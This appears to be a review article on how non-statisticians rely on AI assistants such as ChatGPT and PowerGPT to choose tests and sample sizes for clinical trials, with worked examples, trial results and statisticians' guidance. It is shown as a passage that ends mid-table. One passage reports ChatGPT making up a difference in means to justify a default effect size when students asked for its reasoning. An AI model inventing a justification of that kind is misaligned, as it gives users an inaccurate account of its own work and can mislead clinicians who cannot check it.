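# Overreliance and trust calibration when non-statisticians use AI assistants to design clinical studies

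## Design decisions in a clinical study and what it means to rely on advice about them

A clinical study answers a question about patients by comparing groups of them. Before recruiting anyone, its planners must decide what to measure, what to compare the treatment with, which statistical test to use and how many patients to enrol. Many planners are clinicians without formal training in statistics ("non-statisticians"). To make these statistical decisions, some now consult an AI assistant, a system built on a large language model that answers in ordinary language.

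Overreliance means following the assistant's advice when the advice is wrong. Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust in the assistant on a given question matches the likelihood that it is right. People who favour letting non-statisticians design studies with AI assistants point out that statisticians are scarce. Critics doubt that someone who needs the advice can judge it.

### The outcome and the comparison

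In a two-arm randomised trial of a new drug for high blood pressure, for example, researchers randomly assign half the patients to the new drug and half to the standard one.

The trial's main conclusion depends on the primary outcome, and planners usually base the number of patients on it. "Blood pressure" is too vague. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used guideline for trial protocols, recommends that planners specify the variable they will measure, the form in which each patient's value is analysed, the summary for each group and the time point. In the example these could be systolic pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the final reading, the group mean and six months. A team that instead counts how many patients fall below 140 mmHg discards information, because a patient at 141 then looks the same as one at 180, and the trial becomes less likely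 to detect a real difference. A team that names no primary outcome can later pick the most flattering result. The commentary cites samples of trial protocols with ethics approval in which 18% (Switzerland) and 25% (Denmark) named no primary outcome.

The choice of comparison can bias a trial just as badly. If control patients receive too low a dose of the standard drug, the new one will look better than it is. Planners must also say whether they want to estimate the effect of being assigned to the new drug or of taking it, since some patients will stop taking it.

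Some design decisions are harder to repair than others after recruitment ends. The statistical test is the easiest to change, because a researcher can rerun the analysis with a better one if the data contain what it requires. Nobody can measure blood pressure at a visit that never took place, or go back and give the control group a proper dose. A sample that is too small is almost as hard to fix. The money and staff have usually gone by then, and adding patients because the first result looked promising raises the risk of a false positive unless the protocol planned for it. The statistician Ronald Fisher compared late consultation to asking for "a post-mortem examination". *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* (2025) repeats his remark in explaining why statisticians are so often consulted too late to help.

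### The number of patients

A trial can produce a false positive, which is a finding that two equally good treatments differ, or a false negative, which is a failure to detect a real difference. The significance level limits the risk of a false positive. At a two-sided level of 5%, one in twenty trials comparing equally good drugs will still find a difference, in one direction or the other. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect is real, so at 80% power, one trial in five will miss it.

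Two more quantities describe the patients and the treatment. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely individual readings scatter around their group's mean. If σ is 12 mmHg and the readings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within 12 mmHg of the mean. The effect size, or target difference, Δ, is the difference between groups that planners want the study to detect. They can state it in raw units, here 5 mmHg, or as a fraction of the standard deviation, here 5/12, or about 0.42.

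The formula for the sample size follows from these in a few steps. With n patients per group, the difference between the two group means has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of σ√(2/n). The test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the trial to pass that mark four times in five, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So Δ must equal (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives:

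**n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 144/25 = 90.3, which rounds up to 91**

The trial therefore needs 182 patients with a six-month reading, or 91 per group. If the planners expect to lose a tenth of patients before then, they should enrol 102 per group. *Statistical primer*, an introduction to power calculations, gives the same formula with a table of the multipliers. The formula is an approximation, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) notes that software using the exact distribution of the t-test gives slightly larger numbers. In this example the exact calculation gives 92 per group, so an assistant that answers 92 instead of the textbook formula's 91 has not made a mistake.

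The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the conventional choices of 5% significance and 80% power, which planners rarely dispute. The target difference, however, has to be justified. In *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018) tell planners to pick a difference that is important to patients, clinicians or another group with a stake in the answer, or one that is realistic given earlier evidence. For a definitive trial, it should always be important to at least one of these groups. They recommend asking patients and experts or reviewing earlier studies. Using a "medium" standardised effect of 0.5 from a textbook is their last resort, because it doesn't show whether the difference would matter to anyone. *A randomized, double‐blind clinical trial to evaluate the blood pressure lowering effect* of a salt substitute took its target difference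 of 4.9 mmHg from a previous study. This is common, but a previous result doesn't establish how large a fall in blood pressure is worth having.

The standard deviation should come from earlier studies or a pilot trial in similar patients. According to the SPIRIT commentary, planners tend to guess it too low and set the target difference too high. Both errors make the calculated sample size too small, and the effect is large because the formula squares both quantities.

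| Change to the blood pressure trial | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| None (Δ = 5, σ = 12, 80% power) | 91 |
| Power of 90% | 122 |
| σ of 15 instead of 12 | 142 |
| Δ of 2.5 instead of 5 | 362 |

Suppose the team recruits 91 per group and the true standard deviation turns out to be 15. Power is then about 61%, even though the arithmetic that produced 91 was correct. A published example shows how much the sample size depends on the inputs. *Anjiang formula inhibits PVN microglial activation and lowers blood pressure* (2026) also used a standard deviation of 12.0 mmHg, but with a difference of 10.2 mmHg, and arrived at 30 patients per group even at 90% power. The investigators ran that calculation after the fact, to justify the 85 patients they already had.

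### The test

The right test depends on facts about the data that a clinician usually knows but may not think to mention. Iddagoda (2026), in *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine*, starts with the type of outcome. Systolic pressure is continuous, so the trial can compare two means with a t-test, or use the Mann–Whitney test if the readings are badly skewed. If the outcome is whether a patient got below 140 mmHg, the data are counts in categories, and the trial needs a chi-square test or, in small samples, Fisher's exact test.

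The t-test for independent groups assumes that the two sets of readings come from different people. A study that measures the same patients before and after treatment needs the paired t-test or Wilcoxon's signed-rank test (*Methodological and Statistical Considerations for Cross-Sectional, Case–Control, and Cohort Studies*, 2024). The paired t-test analyzes each patient's own change, which removes the stable differences between people. Monthly readings from every patient are also related to one another and need a model for repeated measurements.

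Follow-up time matters when the outcome is an event such as a stroke. At the end of the trial, most patients will not have had one, and some will have moved away early, perhaps after three months. Survival methods, such as the log-rank test and Cox regression, account for how long each patient was observed. Comparing percentages treats a patient who left after three months without a stroke the same as one who was followed for five years without one.

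Clustering is the easiest feature for planners to overlook. Patients who share a clinic, surgeon or therapist tend to have similar results, so twenty patients of one nurse provide less information than twenty unconnected patients. In a variant of the example, nurses deliver both treatments as coaching programmes, and each nurse sees patients from only one arm. Some nurses are better than others, and if one arm happens to get the better ones, the resulting difference looks like an effect of the programme in an ordinary t-test. A non-statistician could still reasonably choose that test, because the outcome is continuous and the groups are independent.

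Kahan and Morris (2013), in *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials*, simulated trials much like this one, with 10 or 50 therapists, an average of 10 or 20 patients each and no true treatment effect. They ran each scenario 5,000 times. When therapists treated both arms equally, the ordinary analysis gave false positives about 5% of the time, which is the correct rate. When clustering affected the results and the analysis did not account for it, the rate could exceed 20%. An analysis that accounted for the therapists restored the correct rate.

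When patients share a clinic, whether to adjust the analysis for clustering depends on how they came to their nurse. Kahan and Morris show that clustering distorts the false-positive rate only if patients in a cluster have similar outcomes and their treatment assignments are also linked. In some designs, ignoring clustering makes the test too cautious rather than producing too many false positives. Clustering also changes the required sample size. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per nurse and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are. With 18 patients per nurse and a modest ρ of 0.05, the 91 per group becomes about 168. A user who has never heard of clustering has no reason to mention the nurses to an assistant, or to wonder why it did not ask about them.

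### Why clinicians decide without a statistician

The standard advice is to involve a statistician from the start, but researchers have often not done so. *Patient enrollment and logistical problems top the list of difficulties* (Cullati, Courvoisier and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of the lead investigators of studies that the research ethics committee in Geneva approved between 2001 and 2005. Among the completed studies, 74.5% had no statistician on the team and 56% reported no sample size calculation, while 41.9% of the lead investigators had no training in quantitative methods. Those protocols are more than twenty years old and come from one hospital system, but other evidence also shows that researchers often plan studies without statistical advice. *When is enough, enough?* describes a study of 704 papers submitted to two leading medical journals, in which only 52% of the observational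 studies had used statistical advice at the planning stage. In a small 2025 survey of doctors in training, *A mixed methods survey of research education requirements for residents*, 34% always consulted a statistician while planning a project.

Part of the explanation is the limited availability of statisticians. *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, a 2022 systematic review, describes too few statisticians, too little money to pay them and very heavy workloads. Funding is a particular problem before a grant arrives, which is when researchers are designing the study.

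Some researchers also do not think they need help. In *Methodological review of the level of statistical support declared in radiological research* (Pradhan, Parry and colleagues, 2026), statisticians read 50 papers from a radiology journal that makes authors declare their statistical support. They judged that 33 of the studies needed such support, but 13 of those carried the declaration that "no complex statistical methods were necessary". Only four of the 50 papers reported a sample size calculation, and only five explicitly stated a primary outcome. The reviewers drew their own line between complex and simple methods, and most of the studies looked back at existing scans, where a sample size calculation is less routine. Still, 11 of the 13 papers contained a regression model, which is hard to reconcile with the declaration.

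Not all clinicians are overconfident about study design. In a 2007 survey that NEJM Clinician summarised, 28% of clinicians felt able to design their own research with confidence, and almost 80% thought a biostatistician should be centrally involved in most research. Many clinicians apparently want a statistician's help but cannot get it. Without an AI assistant, they would realistically rely on a textbook, a colleague or a guess.

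### Three kinds of assistant

The answer a user gets from an assistant depends partly on how the assistant calculates it. The simplest kind of assistant, when asked about the blood pressure trial, writes the formula and the answer one piece of text at a time, as it writes everything else. It may use the right formula and still make an arithmetic mistake.

A second kind of assistant writes a short program and runs it. In the statistical language R, the function `power.t.test` with a difference of 5, a standard deviation of 12 and 80% power returns 92 per group after rounding up. The arithmetic is now reliable, but the program may calculate something other than what the study needs. If the assistant sets the same function to paired data, R returns roughly half that number and gives no error message. *A structured framework for effective and responsible generative artificial intelligence chatbot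 prompt engineering*, a 2026 guide for health researchers, warns that code and advice from chatbots can contain subtle errors like this, and that an early error can carry into later analyses.

A third kind passes the request to a statistical engine, which is tested software that performs the calculation instead of the language model. PowerGPT, an assistant for sample size calculations, is an example. The model only has to choose the right function and fill in its fields, which leaves less room for improvised code. This does not reduce the risk of a wrong Δ, an overly optimistic σ or an unmentioned group of nurses. Moving from text to code to an engine removes errors of calculation. The remaining errors are mostly about whether the calculation fits the study, and a non-statistician will find those harder to see. Users may also not know which kind they have, since the same product can answer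 one question in text and the next by running code.

### Trust, reliance and the missing feedback

Trust is an attitude towards the assistant, while reliance is what the user does with its advice. They can come apart: a doctor with a grant deadline tomorrow may follow a sample size she doubts. Reliance can go wrong in both directions, and Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, use the terms in the now common way, with overreliance for accepting wrong recommendations and underreliance for ignoring right ones. As rates:

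**Overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations received**

**Underreliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations received**

Both rates are necessary because users with the same overall accuracy can rely on advice differently. For example, if 16 of 20 recommendations are right and 4 are wrong, a user who accepts all of them has an overreliance of 100%, an underreliance of zero and 16 correct decisions. Another user rejects three of the wrong ones and, out of general suspicion, three of the right ones. Her overreliance is 25% and her underreliance is about 19%. If she replaces all three wrong answers with correct ones, she also makes 16 correct decisions.

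Trust calibration applies to each question separately. In this example, a user who trusts every answer at 80% matches the assistant's average accuracy but doesn't know which four answers to check.

*Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) defines overreliance slightly differently, as failing to correct an erroneous recommendation. The difference matters for study design because a clinician may sense that 30 patients per group is too few and reject the number without being able to work out the right one. By the rate above, she has not over-relied, but rejecting the number does not improve her study unless she finds help.

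Much of the research on reliance uses tasks with a known answer. Participants in the experiments by Li and colleagues judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. Similarly, a doctor who checks an AI system's reading of a scan can often learn who was right from a biopsy or the course of the illness. She also has years of training in reading scans and can look at this one herself. Eigner and Händler describe a cycle in which people learn when to trust such a system by receiving its recommendation on a case, making a decision, and then seeing whether the decision was good.

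A non-statistician who asks for a sample size often lacks the training to check the answer, and research experience does not guarantee that training. The 55 surgeons in *Performance of Orthopaedic Shoulder and Elbow Surgeons on a Biostatistical Knowledge Examination* (2023) answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and only 9.1% correctly answered a question on interpreting a confidence interval and statistical significance, although nearly all of them had peer-reviewed papers for journals. Only 4.5% of the surgeons who received the survey replied, so these figures are only a rough guide. Clinicians know better than most statisticians how large a fall in blood pressure is worth having and which patients share a nurse, but they may not know that the required sample size depends on both. *Prompt engineering for accurate statistical reasoning with large language models* (2025) argues that an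 assistant's fluent and authoritative wording makes subtle statistical errors harder to notice.

The last step of the cycle is also mostly missing. If the blood pressure trial finds no significant difference, the drug may not work, the sample may have been too small, or the trial may be the one in five that misses a real effect by chance. A false positive produced by the wrong test looks like a discovery. The finished data show whether the planners guessed σ well, but by then it is too late to recruit more patients.

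*Effect of Semaglutide Combined With Conventional Insulin Therapy on Blood Glucose Control*, a paper from May 2026, shows how such an error can go unnoticed. It reports needing 100 patients per group to detect a difference of 0.41 in fasting glucose, with a standard deviation of 1.52 and 80% power. The standard formula gives 216 per group. With 100, power under the same assumptions is about 48%. Nothing in the paper suggests that an AI assistant was involved. Readers can find the discrepancy only because the paper includes the inputs to the calculation, which many trial protocols omit. In two samples of protocols from 2016 that the SPIRIT commentary cites, 99% gave a sample size, but only 57% and 78% gave the outcome values behind it.

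## The case for giving non-statisticians an AI assistant

Without an AI assistant, a clinician designing a study often can only guess. A good statistician would probably help her more than an assistant would, but the assistant can still improve her study if it is right more often than she would have been alone.

This also weakens the main objection, which is that a non-statistician cannot tell when the assistant is wrong. She cannot tell when her own guesses are wrong either, and if she accepts every answer, she will be right as often as the assistant is. Suppose she would get four decisions in ten right by herself and the assistant gets eight in ten right. Accepting every answer doubles her number of correct decisions, even though her overreliance is 100%, the worst possible score.

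### Guesses and appointments

Evidence on how well researchers guess statistical power comes from psychology rather than medicine. In the surveys behind *Researchers’ Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research*, psychologists who generally ran power analyses described typical studies with an average power of 46%, compared with 42% for those who did not. Both groups fell about 30 percentage points short of the power they wanted. Experience with power analysis had apparently not taught them to judge power by intuition, which is a reason to run the calculation every time.

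Clinical studies planned without a sample size calculation also tend to be small. In the Geneva survey by Cullati and colleagues, 60.9% of the studies with a calculation had more than the median of 100 patients, compared with 30.4% of those without one. The larger studies may simply have had more money for planning.

Many clinicians know they lack this training. In *Clinicians' Perceived Understanding of Biostatistical Results in the Medical Literature*, only 12 of 201 clinicians were completely confident they could judge whether a study had used the right statistical procedures, although 184 were confident they could interpret a method's results. An assistant that picks the right procedure would help these clinicians, but few of them would feel able to check its choice.

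Where statisticians do offer help, they have little time for each request. *4183 Micro-consults* (Taylor and Stewart, 2020) describes the office hours that two statisticians hold for medical researchers at the University of California, Davis. A weekly schedule of six 20-minute appointments replaced a drop-in hour in 2014, and consultations rose from 91 to about 150 a year. At the University of Freiburg, more than 20 scientists handle over 250 requests a year alongside their own research, according to *Exploring the potential of large language models*.

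The Davis figures also complicate the argument that researchers need an AI assistant because statisticians are scarce. Six appointments a week come to about 300 a year, so if the office opened every week, roughly half of its slots went unused. Some researchers evidently do without a statistician even when one is available. An assistant may appeal to them because they can use it late at night, without an appointment and without anyone seeing how basic their questions are.

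Statisticians who use these tools are more cautious. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians*, Dobler, Binder and colleagues (2025) conclude that users must be able to verify the output and correct it if necessary. They were writing for biostatisticians, who can do this. The same rule would deny the assistant to a clinician who has nobody to ask, and she would be left to guess. Freiburg is exploring a compromise in a six-month study of language models as a supporting tool within its consulting service. This could let its statisticians help more researchers, but it would not reach those who never make an appointment.

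### How PowerGPT turns a question into a calculation

The most direct test of the argument is a randomised trial of PowerGPT, the assistant with a statistical engine. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the trial at the University of Pennsylvania and UTHealth Houston, and they describe it and the system in *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*.

The user describes a study in ordinary language, and the language model, OpenAI's ChatGPT, chooses a test. It prompts the user for any inputs the calculation still needs, such as the difference to detect, the standard deviation or the power. It then writes a short request with a named field for each value. For the blood pressure trial, the fields would be `delta` = 5, `sd` = 12 and `power` = 0.8. The request goes to an address that handles only two-sample t-tests, where a Python program passes the values to R's `power.t.test`. The model then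 explains the result in plain language.

The developers set up each test in advance. For the log-rank test, they chose an R function, `ssizeCT.default`, that applies a published method by Freedman. They documented its inputs and converted it into a form the model can call.

Users can also change an assumption and immediately get a new sample size. In one of the paper's examples, a trial with an event rate of 18% aims to detect a reduction of 4 percentage points. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives about 1,300 patients per group at 80% power, or about 2,400 if the target reduction is 3 points. A clinician who sees the number nearly double may start to question her target difference, which she might not do after reading a single answer from a textbook table.

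The system helps less when the user has no effect size in mind. PowerGPT then suggests what Lu and colleagues call "reasonable assumptions" or requests other data, and the engine will turn any suggestion into an exact-looking number.

Researchers can already use the tool. Several universities, including Yale, have piloted it, and Pennsylvania and UTHealth are introducing it in their federally funded clinical research programmes. UTHealth Houston's web page *Transforming Clinical Text into Analytical Insight* links to a public version and lists the trial paper as pending review.

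### The trial

Lu and colleagues randomised 36 people, 18 to PowerGPT and 18 to conventional methods, and analysed the results of 35. The PowerGPT group received brief training. The comparison group could use textbooks, statistical software and search engines, but no AI. Everyone worked through the same eight scenarios within three hours, giving a statistical test and a minimum sample size for each. The scenarios covered three kinds of t-test, a comparison of several means, tests of one and two proportions, and two survival methods (Cox regression and the log-rank test). Three co-authors independently determined the right test for each scenario and agreed every time. If a participant chose the wrong test, the sample size was automatically counted as wrong too.

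| Outcome | PowerGPT | Conventional methods |
|---|---|---|
| Finished choosing a test | 99.3% | 88.9% |
| Right test, among finished tasks | 95.6% | 83.6% |
| Finished the sample size | 99.3% | 77.8% |
| Right sample size, among finished tasks | 94.1% | 55.4% |
| Average time per scenario | 4.0 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

The two accuracy figures exclude unfinished tasks, which makes the comparison group look better because that group left many more tasks unfinished. Counting all tasks, PowerGPT users got 127 of 136 sample sizes right (93.4%) and the comparison group got 62 of 144 (43.1%), a gap of 50 percentage points instead of the reported 39. The times also exclude scenarios that people gave up on. Some non-statisticians in the comparison group spent more than 100 minutes on a single scenario.

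The text of the paper and its figure on expertise together allow a count of the sample-size answers for each group:

| Group (number of people) | Right | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-statisticians with PowerGPT (7) | 53 (94.6%) | 3 (5.4%) | 0 |
| Non-statisticians without AI (9) | 23 (31.9%) | 20 (27.8%) | 29 (40.3%) |
| Statisticians with PowerGPT (10) | 74 (92.5%) | 5 (6.3%) | 1 (1.3%) |
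| Statisticians without AI (9) | 39 (54.2%) | 30 (41.7%) | 3 (4.2%) |

The non-statisticians' accuracy with PowerGPT is 91.38% in the figure but 94.6% in the text. The text is almost certainly right, because seven people with eight tasks each produce 56 answers, and 53 correct answers out of 56 is 94.6%. The figure's 91.38% matches 53 out of 58, which is more answers than the group could have given. For the non-statisticians without AI, the figure shows 31.9% of tasks right, 30.6% wrong and 37.5% unfinished. They finished only 59.7% of their tasks according to the text, so the table above counts two of the wrong tasks as unfinished. It keeps the 31.9%, which matches the overall accuracy in the text.

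These results support the argument from access even on assumptions that favour its critics. A researcher who gets stuck may consult a statistician, and an assistant that always produces an answer removes that reason to seek help. But even if every unfinished task in the comparison group had gone to a statistician who got it right, the non-statisticians in that group would still have had 28% of tasks wrong, compared with 5% for those using PowerGPT.

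Most of the gain came from more accurate calculation. Without AI, people named the right test in 107 tasks but got the right number in only 62. With PowerGPT, they named the right test in 129 tasks and got the right number in 127, as expected from a system that does its arithmetic in R.

### Checking the comparison

The paper's significance tests treat the 136 and 144 answers as independent, although each person gave eight. This is the clustering problem from the blood pressure trial, with participants in place of nurses. Someone who gets one sample size right is more likely to get the next one right, so the reported confidence intervals are too narrow. At the extreme, each person's eight answers would provide no more information than one, and the standard error would grow by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The 95% confidence interval for the 50-point gap would then run from roughly 25 to 76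 points, so the overall advantage would remain statistically significant.

The claim that PowerGPT makes non-statisticians as accurate as statisticians is weaker. It rests on a comparison between groups of seven and ten people. The reported interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 8 points worse to 10 points better, even before any correction for clustering.

The statisticians without AI also did surprisingly poorly, getting barely half of the sample sizes right. In this trial, a "statistician" was anyone with a background in mathematics, statistics or biostatistics. Nobody in the comparison group rated their familiarity with power analysis as advanced, and 12 of the 18 called themselves beginners or had no familiarity at all. A statistician who plans trials for a living would presumably do better, so the trial does not show that PowerGPT can replace one.

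The scoring may have played a part too. The paper explains how the three statisticians decided which test was right, but its main text doesn't specify how close a sample size had to be to count as correct. Standard formulas can give different answers. For a treatment that halves the rate of events, at 80% power, Freedman's method requires 71 events and Schoenfeld's, which is equally standard, requires 66. If the answer key came from the same R functions that PowerGPT calls, a participant who correctly used another formula would have scored zero. That could help explain why only one of the 11 people who finished the log-rank task without AI got it right.

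The gap remains when both survival scenarios are left out. On the other six, PowerGPT users got at least 95% of all sample sizes right, and the comparison group got about 54%. A strict answer key could still have marked people wrong for using the textbook formula for a t-test, which gives 91 for the blood pressure trial where R gives 92. But it would not have affected the choice of test, which PowerGPT users got right in 95% of all tasks and the comparison group in 74%. It also can't explain why the comparison group left 32 sample sizes unfinished and the PowerGPT group left one.

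### From eight scenarios to a clinician's own study

The scenarios had to fix the inputs so that a sample size could be marked right or wrong. Participants therefore did not have to decide how large a difference was worth detecting or find a believable standard deviation, as a clinician must for her own trial. None of the eight scenarios needed a model for repeated measurements or for patients who share a therapist. PowerGPT supports such models, but the trial did not test whether it would select one when a clinician described a study that needed it. Lu and colleagues accept that its performance on less standard problems is unknown.

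The non-statisticians came from computer science, informatics and biomedical science. Practising clinicians may well find formulas harder to use than computer scientists do, and would then gain more from the tool. But they may also describe their studies less completely, which would make the tool less accurate.

The study also can't separate the effect of PowerGPT from that of AI assistance in general, because the comparison group was not allowed to use AI. Lu and colleagues argue that this ban lets them credit the improvement to PowerGPT specifically, but they would have needed a third group with an ordinary chatbot to do so. Most participants in both groups had used ChatGPT before, and a clinician who has never heard of PowerGPT will probably turn to ChatGPT or something similar.

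A later experiment gives some idea of how such a chatbot would have done. Martius, Struck and colleagues (2026), in *PowerMeter*, asked 60 German computer science students to plan a study comparing two groups on a usability score. All 60 used PowerMeter, a step-by-step website without AI. Of these, 29 also used G*Power, a common statistical program, and the other 31 also used ChatGPT 4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. The students had taken a course that covered the basics of power analysis, and their instructions specified a two-sided comparison of means, the significance level and the power.

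With G*Power, 48% of the students got all of these settings right, compared with 73% with PowerMeter and 97% with ChatGPT. However, the paper describes two unsuitable tests from ChatGPT, which would put its rate at 94% at most. Even so, an ordinary chatbot can set up a clearly described calculation better than many students can with dedicated software. This strengthens the case for assistants in general but leaves less room for PowerGPT's engine to improve on them.

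However, the scoring left out the choice of effect size, which ChatGPT handled badly. It often defaulted to a standardised effect of 0.5, and when students asked for a reason, it typically made up a difference in means that would produce 0.5. In some conversations it also miscalculated the sample size. Using R for the calculation would prevent that error, but it wouldn't check whether the effect size was justified.

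### Full reliance by instruction

Lu and colleagues told the PowerGPT group to "rely solely" on the tool for both the test and the sample size. A participant who followed this instruction would accept every answer, right or wrong, so her overreliance would be 100% and her underreliance zero, whatever she thought of the answers. The 94.1% is therefore roughly the tool's accuracy on these scenarios when people type in the questions and copy out the results. The eight wrong sample sizes may be due to errors by the tool or to participants describing the scenarios badly.

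A clinician planning her own trial can overrule the assistant, which could raise or lower her accuracy. Suppose the non-statisticians had rejected one in five of PowerGPT's correct sample sizes and worked out their own, getting these right 32% of the time, as the group without AI did. Their accuracy would have fallen from 95% to about 82%. That is still far better than 32%, so supporters can concede that users may wrongly reject many correct answers. If users instead caught some of the wrong answers and found the right ones, they would do better than the tool alone.

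The trial measured neither effect. It also cannot show how well participants calibrated their trust, because nobody recorded which answers they doubted. Lu and colleagues list user trust as a subject for further research and plan to add input checks. The students surveyed by Martius and colleagues trusted ChatGPT's results about as much as G*Power's, even though ChatGPT sometimes miscalculated. But each student gave only one rating per tool, so the ratings cannot show whether students trusted correct answers more than wrong ones.

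Repeating the PowerGPT trial with participants free to overrule the tool would not settle whether people notice its errors either. With only eight wrong sample sizes among 135 answers, participants would have very few errors to notice. Experiments on overreliance usually plant wrong answers for this reason.

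## The case against leaving the decision to an assistant

Critics worry about cases where an assistant is wrong and the person asking cannot tell, even if it can solve a clearly described textbook scenario. Some would not let an assistant choose the statistical test at all, while others would accept its advice if a competent person checks it.

### A rule against delegating the test

*Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* (Auslander, 2026) is written for computational biologists, who analyse biological data with software. Its second rule is not to delegate the choice of a statistical test to an assistant. Under this rule, an assistant may explain common methods and suggest approaches, provided the researcher checks the suggestions against established statistical resources. The researcher must make the final choice, and must do so before analysing the data.

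Auslander's main reason is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. An assistant makes this easier because the researcher no longer has to know what the alternatives are or how to run them. She can ask for another test, a transformed outcome or a version without the outliers, and get each in seconds. If a drug does nothing and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one after k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23% for five attempts and 40% for ten. Different analyses of the same readings tend to agree, so the real increase is smaller.

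*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) similarly attributes the risk to how easy it is to try again and how many choices are defensible. It deals with experiments on AI systems rather than patients, but a clinician with a finished dataset and an assistant can also try again easily and has many defensible choices. The assistant may even favour the result she wants. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), telling one agent to look for supporting results changed its verdict but barely changed its estimates. Auslander offers no experiment showing that researchers p-hack more when they have an assistant, although it would be surprising if making p-hacking so much easier had no effect.

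### Advice before there are any data

A clinician cannot p-hack by asking an assistant which test to use before her trial starts. She could ask ten times and get ten different tests, but she would have no idea which of them would turn out significant. If she writes one into the protocol and keeps to it, she has met Auslander's condition about timing even if the assistant suggested the test, though it may still be the wrong one.

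However, many clinical studies use existing data, as did most of the radiology papers that Pradhan and colleagues reviewed. A researcher can design and analyse such a study on the same afternoon, so the p-hacking argument applies in full.

Planners of a new trial can also change the inputs to a power calculation until it gives a sample size they can recruit, for example by inflating the expected effect or lowering the stated power. Dames, Climenhaga and Rosenberg (2025), in *Where is the Power in a Power Analysis?*, call this "power hacking". Suppose the blood pressure trial needs 91 patients per group but the clinic can find only 47. Raising the target difference from 5 to 7 mmHg reduces the calculated size to exactly 47, but if the true difference is 5, the trial then has a power of about 52%. Switching to a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, would similarly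 reduce the 91 to 72. PowerGPT lets users change an assumption and see the new number immediately, which is one of its attractions but also makes power hacking easier.

The trial may miss a difference that matters to patients, as Cook and colleagues warned in *Methods for Specifying the Target Difference in a Randomised Controlled Trial* (2014). This harm is different from that of p-hacking.

Researchers were adjusting their assumptions to reach a feasible sample size long before they had AI assistants, sometimes with a statistician's help. *Current sample size conventions*, a critique from 2010, mentions the nickname "sample size samba" and a published dramatisation in which the statistician asks the client, "Where do you want to start fudging?" It also points out that planners often have little choice because of their budgets. Changing a plan after seeing the required sample size is not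 always wrong. *Strengthening Interactions between Statisticians and Collaborators* notes that investigators may revise a study's aims to avoid prohibitive costs. It is dishonest, however, for a team whose trial can reliably detect only a 7 mmHg difference to pretend that 7 was the smallest difference worth detecting, instead of admitting the trial's limit.

The ease of trying again is therefore a weaker objection to design advice than to analysis advice, but Auslander's sixth rule contains an objection that applies equally to both. Auslander distinguishes saving time on a decision the researcher has already made, when she can verify that the output carries it out correctly, from delegating the decision itself, which leaves her unable to evaluate the output. A clinician who has settled on a paired t-test and asks for the R code is saving time, while one who asks which test to use and cannot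 judge the answer is delegating. For code, Auslander goes further and proposes that users should be able to develop the underlying solution without AI. Applied to study design, that standard would exclude most of the people who need the advice.

This is really an argument about competence, and it brings Auslander close to the statisticians who would allow assistants under supervision.

### Advice that a competent person checks

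Dobler and colleagues gave ChatGPT a range of statistical tasks, usually repeating each task in ten separate chats. Based on these tests, they would use it to speed up routine work, such as writing code or drafting the sample size paragraph of a protocol, but would leave the checking and the responsibility for the analysis with the biostatistician.

The results show why Dobler and colleagues want an expert to do the checking. For a cancer trial in which some control patients had switched to the new drug, ChatGPT recommended suitable methods in all ten chats but never produced fully correct code. When it combined the results of several studies in a meta-analysis, it tended to raise methodological problems only if someone asked about them, and many clinicians would not know to ask about clustering, for instance, as a statistician would. ChatGPT often corrected its mistakes once the statisticians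 pointed them out, but this also depends on having someone who can spot them. The models tested, mostly GPT-4o and its near contemporaries, are now old, and Dobler and colleagues expected their assessment to need revision soon.

Users who consistently verify an AI assistant's output may come to trust it to the right degree. This is plausible for a biostatistician, who learns something about the assistant's reliability from every check. A clinician who cannot verify the answers could use the same assistant for years and mainly become more comfortable with it.

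Grambow, Desai and colleagues (2025) surveyed biostatisticians at Duke and Stanford in late 2024 for *Integrating large language models in biostatistical workflows for clinical and translational research*. Of the 69 who replied, 44 used AI assistants at work. Of the 40 who used them for quantitative tasks, 31 used them to write, debug or document code and 23 to explain statistical methods. Of the 41 users who answered a question about errors, 29 had received at least one wrong answer that could have had significant consequences if unnoticed. In one case the assistant swapped exposure and outcome when interpreting an odds ratio, which reversed the meaning. Respondents caught such errors because they knew the subject, checked other sources, tested the code or read the output closely.

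Nobody counted how many answers each person had received, so the 29 out of 41 who reported errors do not give an error rate. Some of the 12 who reported none may have missed theirs. Only a third of those invited replied, and they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Stanford's biostatistics unit, which supplied 25 of the respondents, found in a separate poll of its team that fewer than 15% were using AI in their work.

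The eight principles from Grambow and colleagues require users to have enough expertise to evaluate the output and recommend that colleagues review it too, but they don't reserve any tasks for statisticians. Marcon, Panetta and colleagues (2026), writing on behalf of the Italian Society for Medical Statistics and Clinical Epidemiology in *Will Generative AI Replace Biostatisticians?*, are more specific about who should do what. They welcome assistants that outline an analysis or look for weaknesses in a design, but want people to remain responsible for study design, control of bias and interpretation. They also warn that easier access to statistical analysis raises the risk of misuse.

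| Source | What an assistant may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Auslander | Explain tests, suggest approaches, recall code syntax | The researcher chooses the test before the analysis |
| Dobler and colleagues | Speed up routine tasks, draft code and protocol text | A biostatistician verifies and corrects the output |
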